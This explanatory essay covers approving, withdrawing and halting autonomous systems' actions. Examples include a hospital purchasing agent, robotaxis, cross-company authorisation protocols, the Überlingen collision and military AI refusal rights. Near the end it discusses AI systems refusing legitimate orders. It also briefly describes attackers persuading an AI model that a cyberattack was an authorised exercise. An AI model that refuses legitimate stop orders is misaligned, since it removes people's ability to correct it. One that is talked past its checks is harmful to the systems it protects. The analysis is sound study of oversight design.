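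Rules approved beforehand avoid the queue. A robotaxi company could decide that a car that has waited 60 seconds at a dark signal may cross if its sensors show the way is clear, and must otherwise pull over at the nearest safe place. It could also suspend the service automatically once the average wait exceeds two minutes. The people responsible still make these decisions, but before the emergency, when they have time to test the results.

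### When a blocked action does harm

The case for fail-closed design is strongest when a delay does little harm and the action is hard to undo. If the hospital treated silence as approval, the agent could buy $180,000 worth of pumps while both managers were on leave. A dishonest supplier could also time a request for a holiday weekend, or send so many that nobody could answer them all. Blocking the order prevents this but delays the purchase.

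The argument against blocking until someone answers is that waiting also has consequences. Suppose that crossing a dark junction without confirmation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $100. If a stationary car costs other road users $20 a minute, and the remote worker would always prevent the crash, waiting is worthwhile for up to five minutes. The car should therefore ask if an answer takes 30 seconds, which costs $10, but waiting 9.5 minutes costs $190 and does more harm than good. If an ambulance is behind the car, the limit could be a few seconds.

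These figures are also invented, but they show why a rule that works on an ordinary evening can fail in a blackout. They don't account for who bears the harm. Waymo's precaution reduced the risk of a crash involving its own cars, while much of the harm from waiting fell on fire crews, patients and bus passengers. A company that counts only its own risks will tend to make its vehicles wait too long.

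William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without confirmation. The 7,000 successful crossings give his view some support, but that total doesn't separate crossings that a person confirmed from those the cars made alone. To judge whether the confirmation step was unnecessary, one would need to know how often a remote worker stopped a car that would otherwise have gone.

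Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. That would be a harder test, because an earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights. The cars might then be unable to reach a person for help or find an obvious place to pull over.

The hospital faces a milder version of this problem. If a ward runs out of pumps at night, holding every order until two managers wake up could harm patients. The managers could agree beforehand that the senior nurse on duty may rent up to ten pumps for 48 hours. They could then review each rental the next morning. The $180,000 purchase would still wait until both managers approved it.

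## Getting an approval recognised and withdrawn across organisations

Once both managers have approved the pumps, the order goes from the hospital to the supplier. The supplier then has to decide whether to rely on an approval it didn't witness, and it may not find out if a manager changes her mind.

### Three tiers of shared governance

How well the two organisations can handle this depends on what they have agreed beforehand. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government's industry department (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

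| Tier | In the pump order | Basis for trust | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The purchasing agent passes the order to the hospital's own finance agent | The hospital knows both agents | The hospital alone |
| Federated | The hospital and the supplier trade in a marketplace whose rules both accept | The shared rules and whoever enforces them | Each organisation over its own agents, and the marketplace over what passes between them |
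| Open | The purchasing agent finds an unknown supplier on the internet | Whatever the hospital can verify, which may be nothing | The hospital over its own agent, with anything wider needing collective action |

In a federated arrangement, organisations agree on obligations, liability and disputes, and share infrastructure such as message formats and identity checks. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both national regulators work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. Members may still want different things. For example, the hospital and the supplier both want the sale to go through, but they disagree about the price.

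An organisation enters a tier by choosing where its agents operate, but it can also enter one without noticing. If the hospital built its purchasing agent to deal with sales staff and the supplier replaces them with an agent, the hospital is now dealing with software it doesn't control. The purchasing agent might also follow a supplier's link out of the marketplace to a channel its rules don't cover.

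### Deals that nobody authorised

An agent makes an "unsanctioned transaction" when it agrees a deal with another organisation that its own side didn't authorise. In Reid and colleagues' example, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiations, the person responsible realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

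The correction in this example failed to get from the company's access system to the company's own agent, a step within a single organisation. A hospital that wants suppliers to honour its withdrawals should therefore first make sure that its own software checks the current limit just before it commits.

Differences in vocabulary can cause the same kind of failure. The hospital might use a field labelled "authorised" to mean that two managers agreed, while the supplier uses it to mean that the login worked. Both agents could fill in the same form correctly and still record different deals. A common form prevents this only if the organisations also agree on what its fields mean.

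Reid and colleagues suggest that each agent send the other a structured statement of the terms before committing, so that people and monitoring software can compare the two statements. A clearance period before the deal becomes binding could also give someone time to cancel it before the supplier ships the pumps or engages subcontractors.

### Two organisations with nothing in common

Without a marketplace, the hospital and the supplier may have no common service for checking identities, no agreed vocabulary for permissions and no joint log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) rates this situation against seven requirements, alongside two arrangements inside a single organisation: a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Amazon's Bedrock Agents service.

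| Requirement | In the pump order | MCP server | Bedrock Agents | Two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The supplier can trace the order to the managers | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | The order carries a readable statement of what the agent may buy | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrowing | An agent that passes on work can't pass on more authority than it has | None | None | None |
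| Limits on combined information | The agents can't piece together more than the purchase requires | None | None | None |
| Expiry and withdrawal | A withdrawal reaches everyone still acting on the approval | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Enforcement | An independent check can stop the order at the moment of action | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Audit | Investigators can reconstruct the order from records that resist tampering | Partial | Substantial | None |

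The last column is based on what the protocols can do, not on a test. Surapani and colleagues assembled the two-organisation workflow themselves because none of the 89 sources they reviewed documented a working one. A private system could do better without appearing in the literature. The "substantial" ratings also have limits. For example, Bedrock traces every call to a service account but not to the person the agent is working for.

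All three arrangements share a weakness. A credential passes between components without identifying the task it was meant for, so the supplier can't tell from the hospital's token what the managers approved.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission for one step doesn't establish permission for the next either. An agent that is allowed to read a document isn't necessarily allowed to send it to someone. The hospital's managers might approve the order for the pumps without agreeing to let the supplier see the maintenance records that led to it.

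Separate logs make disputes harder to settle. Suppose a hospital manager withdraws her approval at 10:04 and the supplier accepts the order at 10:07, but the supplier's clock is five minutes slow. The supplier's log records the acceptance at 10:02, two minutes before the withdrawal in the hospital's log. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each participant signs its own entries. A signature would show that the supplier stands by its record, but the record could still be wrong.

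### What the shared protocols carry

Several groups are developing common rules for agents. Surapani and colleagues recorded the status of the main documents on 16 August 2026 and found that no combination of them covers the whole problem.

| Document | Status | What it covers | What it does about human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Project specification, revised on 28 July 2026 | An agent's access to a tool server | A server can put a question to the user, but the access token doesn't identify the person behind the agent |
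| Agent2Agent | Project specification, version 1.0 | Remote agents, their tasks and how they authenticate | A task can wait for input, but the protocol doesn't determine who may give it |
| AIMS | Individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which no working group has adopted | Authentication, delegation and audit | It addresses how human and agent authority interact, but doesn't specify how to withdraw authority for one task |
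| MCP-I and related work at the Decentralized Identity Foundation | Early drafts | Agent identity across organisations | How organisations would interpret each other's policies is still open |
| Paper by NIST's cybersecurity centre | Concept paper | Gaps in identity and authorisation for agents | It names proof of who authorised an action as a gap and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with |

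MCP's access rules build on OAuth 2.1, which is still an IETF draft. With the July revision, an agent can start with a narrow permission and request a wider one when an operation needs it. The hospital could ask a manager to approve the request at that moment. But the wider permission covers only the connection between the agent and one server. If the supplier's agent then passes the job to a manufacturer's agent, MCP gives the supplier's agent no way to show what the hospital approved.

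Payment protocols carry more evidence. AP2, for example, defines signed mandates for checkout and payment, along with receipts. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, warn that a valid payment doesn't determine what the buyer's agent may do with the purchase. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The payment, order and delivery receipt are valid, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. The hospital's pumps could similarly come with a remote-monitoring account that neither manager had considered.

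Checking a more detailed credential needn't take long. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a design by Prakash in which a token carries the limits of each delegation. The design's software verified a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Getting organisations to agree on what the limits mean is harder. They must also settle who may vouch for an agent, whose evidence counts in a dispute and how much of the approval each side has to reveal.

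### The chance that everyone answers

Suppose the hospital, the supplier and the bank must each confirm the pump order before the quotation expires on Friday. Each has a 0.95 probability of answering in time, independently of the others. The probability that all three do so is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or 85.7 per cent

About one order in seven would therefore lapse, even though each organisation answers 95 per cent of requests on time. The share of orders that go through falls to 77 per cent with five organisations and 60 per cent with ten.

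The organisations' delays may not be independent. If only a shared public holiday ever delayed them, all three would always be late together and the joint figure would be 95 per cent. If no two were ever late together, it would be 85 per cent, so the independent case is close to the worst one.

For all three organisations to answer in time in 95 per cent of cases, each would have to do so in 98.3 per cent. If each had a deputy with a 95 per cent chance of answering in time whenever the first approver didn't, the joint figure would rise to 99.3 per cent. Accepting any two answers out of three would give the same figure, but it would let the supplier and the bank commit the hospital to a purchase it hadn't approved.

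### How long a withdrawn approval survives

Suppose the supplier checks at minute 0 whether the hospital's approval still stands, and checks again every ten minutes. A manager withdraws the approval at minute 4. The supplier may continue to act on it for:

10 − 4 = 6 minutes

During that time, the supplier could accept the order in good faith. If withdrawals came at random moments, the average delay would be five minutes and the longest just under ten. Delays also add up when one organisation relies on another's record. If the bank checks the supplier's record at minutes 5 and 15, it learns of the withdrawal 11 minutes after the manager made it.

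The damage depends on how fast the agents work. If the purchasing agent had a standing approval to buy tubing and placed three orders a minute, it could place 18 in those six minutes. Tallam describes a proof by Parakhin that time limits fail because the number of unauthorised actions grows with the agent's speed. Parakhin proposes limiting the number of actions instead. If the agent had to renew its permission after every three orders, at most three could follow a withdrawal, however fast it worked. This wouldn't help with the pumps, where one unwanted order costs $180,000. For an order of that size, the supplier should check that the approval still stands immediately before accepting.

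The hospital could also send out withdrawals without waiting for the supplier to ask. Tallam describes a protocol by Chen that does this within one second. But a network fault can lose the message, and unless the supplier's system is fail-closed, it would then continue to treat the withdrawn approval as valid.

Even with a clearance period, the supplier still needs to check for withdrawals late in the period. If the order becomes binding 15 minutes after acceptance and the supplier checks every ten minutes, it will always see a withdrawal made in the first five minutes but may miss a later one. It can catch most of those it would otherwise miss by checking once more just before the period ends.

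In an open environment, the hospital may not know whom to tell that an approval has been withdrawn. Reid and colleagues explain that there is no reliable way to broadcast that a credential has become invalid unless a central service stays in contact with everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems use credentials that expire quickly and must be replaced often, which works poorly for long-running agents.

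The organisations must also agree on what a withdrawal cancels. In Zhou and Zhang's VERA system, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains. This makes sense if two departments use the same agent for separate jobs, but it would be wrong for the pump order, where either manager's withdrawal should be enough to stop the purchase. A refund may not cancel everything either. In Zhu and Wang's example, a buyer gets the money back while the purchased credential stays active.

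### The organisation that nobody asked

An action can also affect an organisation that never received a request. For example, the hospital's order might take the supplier's last 60 pumps, which a neighbouring clinic had expected to buy. The hospital, the supplier and the bank could all approve the order without knowing about the clinic.

A 2026 case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how late an affected body can hear about an action. The portal was accessed in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government in September, and a hearing followed in October.

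The notice came at least 63 days after the access, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. A confirmation gate doesn't protect a body that is never asked to confirm, and a body can't use its power to halt a system until it knows there is something to stop. A strict duty to notify could have shortened only the time between discovery and notice, which was between one and 60 days. OpenAI discovered the access at least a month after it happened, and only better monitoring could have reduced that delay.

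Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations in a federated arrangement share incident reports. That would help the members, but a public body outside the arrangement would still hear of an incident only if someone chose to tell it or the law required them to.

Sometimes a decision affects too many people to ask them all. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't based on language models and had no explicit way to communicate with each other. Each company could have approved its own algorithm without consulting the drivers who paid the higher prices.

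### Contracts, registries, operators and a right to halt

The remedies differ mainly in how quickly a withdrawal takes effect and whom they leave out.

| Remedy | How the supplier recognises an approval | How a withdrawal takes effect | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties agree what counts as evidence | The hospital gives notice within a cancellation period | Anyone who hasn't signed |
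| Shared registry | The supplier looks up the approval's current status | The hospital changes the entry | Anyone who doesn't use the registry |
| Common operator | The operator checks the approval before passing on the order | The operator blocks the order | Anyone dealing outside the platform |
| Right to halt | The right doesn't help with recognition | The affected party orders a stop | Anyone who hears too late |

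The hospital can already use a contract to define "authorised", require the supplier to check for withdrawals before accepting an order, and specify who pays if it doesn't. However, people settle disputes more slowly than autonomous systems act, and the number of separate agreements grows quickly. Twenty organisations that all trade with one another would need 190 contracts between pairs, or one framework that all 20 join.

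A shared registry would let the supplier check an approval seconds before relying on it. Someone trustworthy would have to run the registry and confirm who made each entry. Reid and colleagues note that agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free service that issues security certificates to websites. A registry could also overstate how many independent parties are involved, because two registered approvers might belong to the same person. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

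A common operator, such as a marketplace, can enforce a message format, impose a delay and pause trading, as well as keep records. But it becomes a single trust domain, so a fault or compromise there could affect both the hospital and the supplier. An operator that earned a fee on each sale would also have a reason to keep the clearance period short.

Only a direct right to halt the system helps an affected party outside the arrangement. A regulator can create such a right, as California did with its new robotaxi rules, which let local emergency officials order driverless vehicles out of an area. This is harder to arrange for software agents that work across several platforms. According to Reid and colleagues, no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure in an open environment, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering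 a halt.

If many organisations had the right to halt an order, they would also stop some legitimate work. If three organisations each wrongly stopped 2 per cent of good orders, independently of one another, 5.9 per cent of good orders would stop. With 20 organisations the figure would be about 33 per cent. Mistakes would do less harm if each halt were temporary and the organisation then had to give its reasons or let the order continue.

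Surapani and colleagues point out that the operators of tools and services have to build the checks these remedies require, while much of the benefit goes to the organisations that delegated the work. The supplier would be paying to protect the hospital from the hospital's own agent. The hospital could offer to share the cost, or the contract could make the supplier liable for orders it accepts without checking.

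For the pump order, the best starting point seems to be a contract that requires the supplier to look up the approval just before accepting the order. This doesn't depend on an unfinished standard, but it wouldn't help the neighbouring clinic.

### Live systems and paper designs

Some agents already work across real organisations. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for certain Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. Cardholders can authorise an AI agent to make purchases, and the merchant and the banks on both sides can recognise that an agent carried out the transaction. This is the closest live example to the pump order that Reid and colleagues describe. But recognising an agent is a smaller task than confirming that two particular managers approved 60 pumps, and it doesn't show how quickly a withdrawal would reach a merchant. Card companies also have an advantage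 because their members already accept common rules.

Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. People still represent the suppliers, and they can question an odd request that another agent might accept. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks shared patterns, but not customer data, to detect fraud. The trial tested cooperation between organisations, not whether they could recognise each other's approvals.

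There is much less evidence for the designs that carry an approval from one organisation to another. Surapani and colleagues found that most mechanisms in the research they reviewed had been tried only with a single agent or inside a single organisation. They found evidence of agents using OAuth only within a single organisation, although it has long worked between organisations on the web. Chen's and Parakhin's results are mathematical proofs about their models. In one test, Zhu and Wang's system accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but these were prepared examples rather than dealings between companies.

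Surapani and colleagues also propose tests that could fill part of this gap. In one, a company asks another company's agent to verify an invoice, and investigators must be able to trace the resulting database query back to a person at the first company. In another, a user authorises an agent to query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Queries made before the withdrawal must succeed, a query at minute 50 must fail, and the system must properly handle any query already running when the withdrawal arrives.

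The hospital and the supplier could run a similar test with imaginary stock. The hospital would approve three orders, withdraw all three approvals at minute 4, and send the orders at minutes 5, 9 and 11. The supplier would accept the first two and refuse the third if it checked approvals only every ten minutes, but it should refuse all three if it checked before accepting each order. As in any paired test, they would also need to send orders with valid approvals at the same times.

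## When a person and a machine give opposite orders

Suppose the hospital adds a program that checks every order against safety recalls. Both managers approve the pumps, but the program blocks the order because the manufacturer has recalled that model. The managers know the recall covers only an older batch, but the program's data doesn't include batch numbers. Unless the hospital has already decided which instruction takes priority, someone has to settle the conflict before the quotation expires.

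### Four ways to settle a conflict

| Rule | In the pump order | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed precedence | The managers' approval always outranks the recall program, or the reverse | The higher-ranked party may have worse information, or someone may not know the ranking |
| The most cautious instruction wins | Any stop blocks the order, whoever gives it | Stopping can be the dangerous choice |
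| Authority divided by phase or place | The hospital decides until it sends the order, and the supplier decides afterwards | Someone outside the area may see the danger first |
| Referral to a higher body | The hospital's head of equipment safety decides | That person may be slow or out of reach |

Fixed precedence is quick because nobody has to discuss the case. In traffic law, for example, a police officer's hand signals outrank the traffic lights, since the officer may know about a crash around the corner. But a ranking that works for one subject may not work for another. The recall program may be reliable about recalls and have no data on shortages, so it shouldn't outrank the managers on everything.

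Following the most cautious instruction works well for purchases, where a halted order is only an unsent draft, but badly for a car on a railway crossing, which has to clear the tracks before it can stop safely. The rule also doesn't settle which instruction to follow when both are precautions, such as telling an aircraft to "climb" and to "descend".

A higher body can weigh both sides if there is time. The head of equipment safety could probably settle the recall question within an hour, but two airliners on a collision course have less than a minute, so their pilots can't wait for a ruling.

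### One controller and two screens

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided at nearly 35,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* identifies them as Bashkirian Airlines Flight 2937, a passenger flight from Moscow to Barcelona, and DHL Flight 611, a cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the collision.

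The aircraft were over Germany, but a control centre in Zurich, run by the Swiss company Skyguide, was responsible for them. One of the two controllers on duty had gone to rest at about 21:15 (all times are UTC), a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians' work on the equipment that night removed the visual warning of conflicts from the remaining controller's screen and disconnected the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres.

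The remaining controller had to use two workstations with different radio frequencies. He was also handling a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen. He tried seven times to telephone the airport there, but the backup telephone system had a fault. Meanwhile the Boeing and the Tupolev were approaching each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet.

At 21:33:24, about two minutes before the collision, an alarm alerted a controller at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe. Staff there tried to telephone Zurich 11 times but never got through. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first. The BFU considered that the staff had done all they could, and that a broadcast would have confused everyone involved.

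### How the two orders crossed

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It queries the transponders, radio devices that report altitude, on nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how soon the aircraft will be at their closest. At high altitude, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as "climb" or "descend", for the pilots to carry out. The two aircraft's systems coordinate, so if one crew gets "climb", the other gets "descend".

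| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | The crew receives no instruction |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the captain begins one within about two seconds |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | The descent continues |
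| 21:35:10 | The descent continues | TCAS advises a faster descent, and the captain complies |
| 21:35:19 | The descent continues | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the descent continues | The descent continues |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then gave a second instruction, which ended the discussion. He also told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left, and gave its altitude as 36,000 feet, although it had already begun to descend.

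The controller didn't know that the system had issued any advisory. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. The Boeing's crew reported their manoeuvre 23 seconds after the advisory, when the radio channel first became free. Part of their report overlapped a call from the Airbus on the controller's other frequency.

The standard manoeuvre, 1,500 feet per minute, changes an aircraft's altitude by 25 feet each second. TCAS allows pilots five seconds to react, which left 31 of the 36 seconds before the collision. If both crews had followed their advisories, the gap between them could have reached roughly:

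2 × 31 × 25 = 1,550 feet

The real figure would have been somewhat lower, because an aircraft takes time to reach that rate. Each second one crew spent resolving the contradiction would have reduced the gap by about 25 feet, so the crew had no time to refer the question to anyone.

TCAS could reverse an advisory when a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at almost the same rate and never met that condition.

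### Rules that pointed both ways

The crews had learned different rules, and some of the documents behind them contradicted themselves:

| Document | What it told pilots in 2002 |
|---|---|
| International rules of the air | Pilots remained responsible for avoiding a collision, including by manoeuvres based on TCAS |
| International operating procedures | TCAS assisted pilots, who kept full authority to choose a course of action |
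| International technical standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS was a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow its advisories except in an emergency |
| Tupolev operating manual | Lookout and controllers' instructions came first, but manoeuvring against an advisory was prohibited |
| Boeing operator's manual | Pilots must start the advised manoeuvre immediately and never do the opposite |

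The first three came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which put its clearest warning in a technical volume that pilots were unlikely to read. A Tupolev pilot could find support in the same manual for obeying either the controller or TCAS.

This kind of conflict had happened before. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) collected earlier incidents for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. In the first, a controller gave an instruction opposite to a TCAS advisory. The bulletin was still being prepared when the aircraft collided.

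The BFU found two immediate causes, which were that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the advisory. It also blamed the inconsistent rules and the management that had accepted a single controller at night. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

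### What the new rule fixed

In October 2002, the German investigators recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an account on a pilot's website, notes that ICAO has since adopted this order of precedence. A pilot may still depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft.

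Ranking the machine above the controller made sense in this situation because TCAS coordinated its advice to the two crews, whereas the controller was speaking to only one of them and didn't know what the other was doing. TCAS also had more recent data. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent became visible there only eight seconds before the collision.

The rule applies only to the last half-minute or so before a possible collision. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart the rest of the time. The Tupolev's manual also gave the terrain warning system priority over TCAS.

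People don't always follow a rule, even when it is clear. In 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to a summary of the Swiss report that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed its advisory at first but then obeyed the controller instead.

The rule also meant that the controller could learn of an advisory only from a pilot's radio call. ICAO procedures already barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported an advisory, but in Zurich the report came late and the controller missed it. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send advisories to the ground automatically.

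Deciding whether a pilot should obey TCAS or a controller would not fix the other faults, which needed separate remedies. A later version of TCAS improved the logic for reversing an advisory. The investigators asked Switzerland to keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times and to have telephone systems redirect calls when the main line fails.

### Stopping robotaxis and drones

Other fields divide the right to stop a system in different ways:

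| System | Who may order a stop or diversion | Channel | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in California | Local emergency officials | An electronic notice covering an area, or a call to the company | Written plans for first responders |
| Drones sharing airspace | The authority responsible for the airspace | A notice that private service suppliers pass to drone operators | Field demonstrations |
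| Uncrewed military systems | The commander or operator | The chain of command and a data link | Briefings, simulations and staff exercises |

California's area notices don't settle every conflict at the scene. A firefighter may wave a car forward while its remote operator tells it to wait. The car should usually obey the firefighter, who can see the hose or ambulance it is blocking. It should still refuse to drive into a person, whatever the gesture appears to mean.

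A written plan can include the number a fire crew should call, but it can't show whether anyone will answer. A joint drill before the December 2025 outage might have exposed the long waits on Waymo's hotline if dispatchers had called while hundreds of simulated cars were also requesting help.

In drone traffic management, private companies check flight plans and exchange information so that air traffic controllers don't have to speak to each drone's pilot. The public authority keeps control of the airspace. Under European Union rules, for example, controllers can temporarily reduce the area open to drones when a crewed aircraft needs the space.

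The US Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and Virginia Tech demonstrated a similar arrangement in June 2019. Drones were delivering packages, studying wildlife, surveying a cornfield and filming for television when a helicopter had to take a crash victim to hospital. The helicopter's pilot asked to reserve the airspace. Nearby operators received an alert, and the delivery flights changed route until the reservation ended. The other three operations continued because they were clear of the helicopter's path.

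The demonstration shows that an urgent request can pass through private companies and stop only the flights that are in the way. It was a prepared event with cooperative participants, so it provides little evidence about how often an alert would fail or what would happen if an operator ignored one.

### Command of uncrewed military systems

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) analyses the US defence department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If a weapon can't complete an attack as the operator intended, it should request further input or end the attack.

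In an opinion piece for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Burak Oktenli proposes a fail-closed gate outside the AI model. It would abort a high-stakes action unless it was authorised within a limited time. The system could move a sensor by itself, but a person would have to approve a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

This default protects people near the target from a strike that nobody authorised. But if a defensive system aborted while a missile was approaching a ship, the crew could die. A commander can authorise such a defence in advance, within limits on place, time and target, but only if they foresee the attack. Oktenli doesn't report any trial of the design.

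In a coalition, each country remains responsible for its own forces. In some coalition air operations, a national representative called a "red card holder" can refuse a mission on their country's behalf. The refusal covers only that country's aircraft, so the coalition commander may still assign the mission to another member. A country that refuses a strike because of the danger to civilians may therefore change who carries it out without preventing it.

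Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe how commanders check that subordinates have understood an order. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission, the commander's intent and their own tasks. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including the risks and how they will coordinate with neighbouring units. These checks could reveal that two units have different ideas about who may stop a drone.

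Larger exercises test whether people can apply these arrangements under pressure. The US Army's Warfighter exercises connect several levels of command through a simulation and set them against human opponents who can choose their own tactics. Staff exercises let people practise exchanging information and orders without deploying the whole unit.

Madison and colleagues cite the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, when an American aircraft mistakenly attacked US Marines, as a warning about poor coordination. The units had relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and communication broke down. The battle shows why commanders check that people have understood an order as well as received it, though one case can't show how often briefings prevent such mistakes.

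### What a rehearsal can show

A software test can confirm that a stop command works, and a rehearsal can also show whether the right person knows they are allowed to give it, can reach the system and will be believed.

Zurich had a second, audible alarm for conflicts. It went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it. Technical checks later found no malfunction, so the alarm would have passed a test on its own. A rehearsal with one controller and a room full of technicians might have exposed the problem, and might also have shown that neighbouring centres couldn't telephone Zurich during the maintenance work.

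The crews' training differed too. Both of the Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had received theoretical training and practised with the equipment in a cockpit on the ground, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS. The Boeing's captain complied within about two seconds. Simulator training may have helped, but his quick response doesn't prove it, because the Boeing's manual was also clearer and the controller gave its crew no contrary instruction.

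The hospital and the supplier could rehearse what happens when a manager orders a stop just as the supplier's agent confirms shipment. They should hold the exercise on a Friday evening, with the other manager away and the supplier's usual contact off duty. The organisers would record how long it took to reach someone with authority, whether the pumps would have left the warehouse, and who each side thought was in charge. In some runs, an impostor should give the stop order so that the supplier also practises refusing a false order.

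Rehearsals are too slow and expensive to repeat often enough to measure rare failures. If ten independent rehearsals all succeeded, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26 per cent, because a system that failed that often would pass all ten about one time in 20. Automated tests are better for estimating such rates because they can run thousands of times. Rehearsals are more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to include in the automated tests.

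### Whether a machine may refuse

One position is that a machine should never be able to overrule a person with legitimate authority. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a state should control the rules under which its military AI refuses a request. The paper responds to a dispute earlier in 2026 between Anthropic and the US defence department. According to press reports it cites, the department treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after disagreements over restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

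Wei and Shu worry that a supplier could update or withdraw a model and so change what an army can do. They want the state to own the software that checks requests and authorises actions, and to be able to replace one supplier's model with another's. Their system could still block an action, but under the state's rules. The design is conceptual and untested.

The strongest objection is that a state that controls every refusal can also remove them all. A supplier's restrictions act as an outside check, much as the bank in the pump order can decline a payment that both managers want. The supplier may also know that its model is too unreliable for a particular use. But nobody elected the supplier, and a commander may discover the restriction only when lives are at stake.

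A machine's refusal can also enforce a commander's own rules. In 2015, US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues attribute the attack partly to a failure to positively identify the target. A weapon that refused to fire without that identification would have disobeyed the order to fire but followed the rules of engagement.

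An order may also look legitimate when it isn't. Oktenli describes a 2025 cyberattack in which the attackers convinced an AI model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. He takes this as a reason to put the check outside the model, where attackers can't persuade the system to skip it. The incident is also a reason to be cautious about refusals that depend on the model's own judgement, because an attacker could persuade a model that a genuine order was fake.

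Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let a toddler switch it off. Überlingen is a harder case because the controller had legitimate authority over the Tupolev's route, while the child has none over the car. The BFU agreed in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but pointed out that a pilot has no better basis for one than TCAS provides. Under the resulting rule, the pilot still flies the aircraft but follows TCAS's advice over a controller's instruction.

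It seems reasonable to let a machine refuse to start a harmful action if it gives its reason and another authorised person can review the refusal in time. Refusing to stop is more dangerous, because it removes the protection people need when the machine is wrong. Designers should allow a machine to refuse to stop only during a short, predefined manoeuvre to a safe state, such as driving off a railway crossing.

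The recall program could follow the same principle. It could hold the pump order, show the managers the recall notice and ask for the batch numbers. The head of equipment safety could then release the order if the supplier confirmed that the recall didn't cover those pumps. But if a manager told the purchasing agent to stop, the agent should stop without asking for proof.
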